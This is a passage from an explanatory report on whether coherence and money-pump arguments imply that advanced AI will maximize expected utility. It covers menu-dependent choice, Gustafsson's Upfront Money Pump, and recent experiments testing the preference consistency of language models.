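Some writers on AI infer from coherence arguments that advanced systems will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the inference fails if outcomes can be whole histories of the world, including the system's own actions. Take any policy, a rule that fixes what the system does after each possible history. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step and would score less by departing from it, so it maximizes U. This is the same method as scoring menu-tagged options 1 or 0, with the history in place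 of the menu.

A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes a utility function, as does one with a randomly chosen policy. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems, but argues that this would follow from facts about the people who build them, not from the theorems. He also expects a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

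Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace offers a more promising reply, arguing that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that they entail it. A system that wants certain results, and finds that its choices work against each other, can get more of what it wants by changing its choices. It has no reason to decide that it wanted the exact history those choices produced all along. But this assumes that the system already cares about results to some degree, and Shah's construction shows that coherence alone does not guarantee this.

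The claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility has content only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose a system swaps A for C, then C for B, and then gives up B and a penny to get A back, judging each swap by what it would hold afterwards. If outcomes are just holdings, A minus a penny must be at least as good as B, B as good as C, and C as good as A, so no utility function that values the penny fits these choices. But if outcomes are histories, a function that gives this exact sequence the top score fits them.

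Describing options only by holdings, or only by snapshots of the world at one moment, is too strict as a general rule. Under it, Dr. Chang's choice would count as inconsistent, since the same child may recover whether he draws lots or chooses her. The rule would also exclude an AI system that refuses to lie while completing a task. Shah himself notes that utility functions over snapshots cannot capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have such a function.

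A more workable restriction is to count histories as different outcomes only if they differ in features that we have independent evidence the system cares about, and to specify those features before examining the behaviour in question. The evidence might come from what its developers rewarded in training or from how it acts on other tasks. If it reliably avoids lying elsewhere, honesty can be part of the outcome. If nothing suggests that it values trading in a circle, paying a penny to end up where it started counts against the claim that it maximizes expected utility.

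## Can a menu-dependent chooser be exploited, and what follows for AI?

Paying a penny to end up where you started is a mistake only if you wanted to keep the penny. Arguments that advanced AI will maximize expected utility usually rely on losses like this, which are losses by the agent's own standards. An influential example is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), whose argument has four steps.

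1. An agent wants certain things, and prefers more of each to less.
2. If no consistent set of relative values and probabilities fits its choices, it is following a dominated strategy. Some other strategy would have brought it more of something it wants and no less of anything else.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies that humans can detect.
4. So, as far as humans can tell, its choices will at least roughly fit a utility function weighted by probabilities.

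In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations of the second step, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three fewer apples than she started with.

Yudkowsky notes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, which is why the third step refers only to what humans can detect. He describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real proof. He also says that someone may prefer particular apples to others, so his argument doesn't rule out the dinner guest valuing an apple from a full basket more than the last apple left.

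### A pump that works despite foresight

Alice would have done better by planning ahead, and so would many victims of simple money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it would swap A for C, C for B, and then B for A minus a small fee. But if it knows the offers in advance, it can see that taking B would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it swaps A for C and stops.

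Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers in what he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent starts with A and knows that the trader will make up to three offers. The first is to pay the fee and keep A. If the agent declines, the second is to swap A for B, and if it declines again, the third is to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading, and an agent that declines all three keeps A for free.

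The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus the fee and B. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it pays if the fee is small enough.

This reasoning requires preferences that stay fixed across menus. At the first offer, the agent compares A minus the fee with B, although some plans would still lead to A or C. Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant, so those other outcomes don't affect the comparison. If the agent's ranking could vary with the menu, we would have to decide whether the menu is the two outcomes it foresees or all four that some plan could reach.

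The reasoning also requires decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point in a sequence depends only on the outcomes still available. At the third offer, the agent compares A with C and ignores the B it has turned down. Someone who fasts because she could have eaten well takes into account what she has turned down, so she violates the principle unless we count her refusal as part of the outcome.

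This money pump does not work on the dinner guest, because her preferences contain no cycle. To exploit her, a trader would have to change the menu over time.

### One cent for an apple

The following example was invented for this report. A basket holds two identical apples. The guest can pay one cent to choose from the basket now, or she can wait until someone else has taken an apple and then choose between the last apple, which is free, and nothing. She never takes the last apple, so she foresees that waiting would leave her with nothing. An apple is worth more than a cent to her, so she pays.

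She has paid for something she could have had for free if all apples count as the same outcome. But she has not if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome, because nobody offered her a polite apple for free. Suppose she values a polite apple at 10, nothing at 0, the last apple at −5 and a cent at 0.01. Paying a cent for a polite apple gives her 9.99, while waiting gives her 0 if she then takes nothing and −5 if she takes the last apple. An expected-utility maximizer with these values would pay.

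Baccelli imagined a twin who behaves like the polite guest but doesn't care about manners. He also pays the cent, so the host earns the same from both guests, but only the twin gets nothing in return.

Yudkowsky's essay does not mention Sen, so its connection to his critique is an inference. The test in a money-pump argument is whether the agent's choices lose it something it cares about. That is the kind of external reference Sen asked for, so his objection to purely internal consistency does not refute the argument. The argument also explains why an agent might want to be consistent. But it counts only against choices that are losses given the agent's aims, and the guest's payment is not a loss, because she pays to be polite, as a vegetarian might pay extra for a meal without meat.

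### Keeping to a plan

The guest could save her cent by deciding at the outset to wait and take whichever apple is left. That plan would solve the twin's problem, but the guest would have to break her norm to follow it.

The same method can protect any menu-dependent chooser who knows where each plan leads. She treats all the results her plans could reach as a single menu, chooses once from it, and keeps to the plan that leads to her choice. She also never chooses an option with a fee when the same option without the fee is on the menu (if X⁻ is X minus a fee and X ∈ S, then X⁻ ∉ C(S)). So she never ends up with X⁻ when she could have had X, even though her choice function may violate alpha, beta or gamma in other ways.

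In resolute choice, someone keeps to a plan she would otherwise abandon. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, because what she does at the end depends on a plan she made earlier. Gustafsson examines six ways of being resolute and rejects them all.

A resolute agent might act against its preference at the later step. Gustafsson objects that the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. The plan looked good at first because it was better than having no plan, but by the last step the agent prefers the alternative to carrying on.

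Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences or make it unable to deviate. Gustafsson replies that if the agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones still look irrational. People can also usually depart from a plan they have made. Moreover, the original problem did not include an initial option to change one's preferences or bind oneself, and such an option could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive.

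The agent might care about sticking to its plans, or about not being a money pump. Gustafsson thinks such concerns belong among its ordinary preferences, whether they started as second-order preferences or as part of how it describes outcomes. He finds them hard to justify as ordinary preferences, because having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it, and a lost chance to have A for free is a sunk cost.

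Under the most modest policy, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent prefers to deviate. It can help an agent that cannot rank its options, but Gustafsson doesn't think it is irrational for such an agent to deviate.

These objections are convincing against an agent that cares about its past only to avoid being exploited. They are weaker against those of Sen's choosers who have other reasons to care about the past, such as the person who fasts.

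The objections also matter less for predicting what an AI will do than for judging whether it is rational. A program that carries out its plan whatever it would now prefer keeps its penny, even if Gustafsson is right to call it irrational. He points out that people can still depart from their plans. Software could be made unable to do so, but someone would have to design it that way.

### How strong is the pressure on AI systems?

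Yudkowsky's second step goes further than the theorems usually cited for it. Elliott Thornley states this objection in the title of a post, *There are no coherence theorems*, listed in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem does not address losses. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

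An argument from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility therefore has to defend each axiom separately. The most contested is completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers A to A⁻ but cannot rank B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, and end up worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps, and it can avoid the loss by adopting a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead, this rule never requires it to act against those preferences.

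The rule resembles the modest policy that Gustafsson rejected. He objected that breaking such a rule would not be irrational, but that does not give a system a reason to break it. This dispute is independent of Sen's apple example, because gaps in a fixed ranking do not violate alpha.

Defenders of coherence theorems reply that every theorem has assumptions. For instance, one can easily prove that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences have no cycles. But having a price for every swap already assumes completeness. John Wentworth and David Lorell later posted *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* on LessWrong, so the search for better theorems has continued.

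Continuity is another gap. Gustafsson says his argument for this axiom is only "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that violates it may pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, but it is not certain to lose.

There are practical reasons to doubt the third step, that advanced AI will avoid exploitable behaviour. A flaw in an agent's preferences costs it money only if someone knows about the flaw and can arrange the right trades. Someone who wants to take advantage of a system could instead lie to it or threaten it, and maximizing expected utility does not protect against that. Complete consistency also takes computing power and development effort that might be more useful elsewhere. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, but many companies survive.

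Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely that situation is. But a forecast about AI depends on how likely exploitation is, so the pressure on AI systems to avoid exploitable preferences will be strongest where they trade often with capable opponents.

Grace's claim that coherence arguments imply a force but don't guarantee the result therefore seems more defensible than Yudkowsky's conclusion. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the force acts only on entities whose own choices might thwart their preferences. By that standard, only the guest's twin, not the guest, has a reason to change.

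Training could still change an agent that chooses like the guest. If developers reward a shopping agent only for spending less, it will learn to take the last apple, whether or not it cared about manners before. That pressure comes from how the developers measure success, and it would act on a perfectly coherent agent too.

### What language models do when the menu grows

Some AI systems can already be exploited. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found intransitive preferences in language models, which a money pump could exploit. He also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but far fewer in models that spent more computation on reasoning. This is some evidence that models become more coherent as they become more capable.

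Other researchers have tested the effect of adding an option. They usually check the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that an added option must not change the odds between two existing ones. This is stricter than alpha. If adding an option lowers a model's odds of choosing x over y from 9:1 to 7:3, the model violates independence, but x is still its most likely choice.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a pre-registered test with 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. Jev labeled texts such as customers' questions to a bank. For each text, the researchers measured the odds of the correct label against its strongest rival, then added a third label.

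Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than random variation could explain. Where both original labels were plausible, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. Even a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had this effect. On the banking questions, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the model's top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of the rival changed it in 15%. These figures overstate violations of alpha because they include random changes and cases where the model chose the new label.

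Rajput and colleagues could remove the menu dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but this lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Another model, which scores every label separately, had nearly constant odds as the menu changed. On the harder texts, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% when unrelated labels brought the total to 255. The accuracy of Jev, the menu-dependent model, fell only from 72.9% to 62.7%, so at least in this task, it was more accurate with the long list.

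Labelling has right answers, so we can learn little about preferences from it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. On their index, 1 means the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stayed the same. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 in a single comparison would mean the odds had changed about fifteenfold.

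The models' rankings of the portfolios were more stable than their odds of choosing each one. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they scored between 0.857 and 1 for transitivity. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the added portfolio mainly affects how strongly a model prefers one option, which changes its choice only when it is close to indifferent. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026. The largest shifts occurred in models that were also sensitive to the order of the options, so some of the effect is probably a response to layout.

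A single ranking may not describe these systems well even when the menu doesn't change. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether one ranking plus independent random noise could produce models' choices between pairs of options. The inconsistencies were too large for that in every model and dataset tested. Kalai and colleagues' idea of explaining a chooser's decisions with several orderings may therefore suit language models too.

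None of these experiments gave a model a norm that would justify its response to the menu. A test of Sen's kind could offer a model the last apple twice, once when the host has already eaten and once when he has not. The model would be responding to manners if it refused only when the host had not eaten, but not if it refused equally often in both cases.

### Training models to obey the axioms

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using choice axioms to evaluate models and perhaps to train them. Developers would generate artificial choice problems, record a model's answers and calculate a penalty for violating the axioms, without needing correct answers or human ratings. He describes penalties for incoherent probabilities, for inconsistent purchases, and for investments that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain.

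The purchasing test gives a model a budget and a list of prices, then repeats with other budgets and prices. If the model buys bundle x when it could afford bundle y, it must not buy y on another occasion when x would have cost less. The same rule applies to longer chains of purchases. The penalty for a violation is the smallest percentage by which all the budgets must be reduced, when working out what the model could have afforded, for the conflict to disappear.

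Andrews does not discuss Sen or menu dependence, but his formula implies that the test can penalize choices guided by a norm. Suppose a shopping agent has $12 to spend on fruit and leaves most of the cheaper fruit for poorer customers. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys two apples and five oranges. When the prices are reversed, it buys five apples and two oranges. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $9, so the agent's choices conflict. The budgets must be shrunk by a quarter to remove the conflict, so the penalty is 0.25.

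The agent may still rank outcomes consistently when those outcomes include what it leaves for others. The test can't detect this because it records only prices and purchases. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, but putting the norm into the role would not change the calculation. The developers would have to count fruit left for others as one of the goods or leave such problems out, and either way they would first need to know about the norm.

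Andrews says that coherence is not enough, since a coherent model may have terrible aims, and that the choice of axioms matters. He intends the penalties to supplement other training signals. If developers used the penalties heavily, models would act more like utility maximizers over whatever goods the developers had listed, even if nobody tried to exploit the models.
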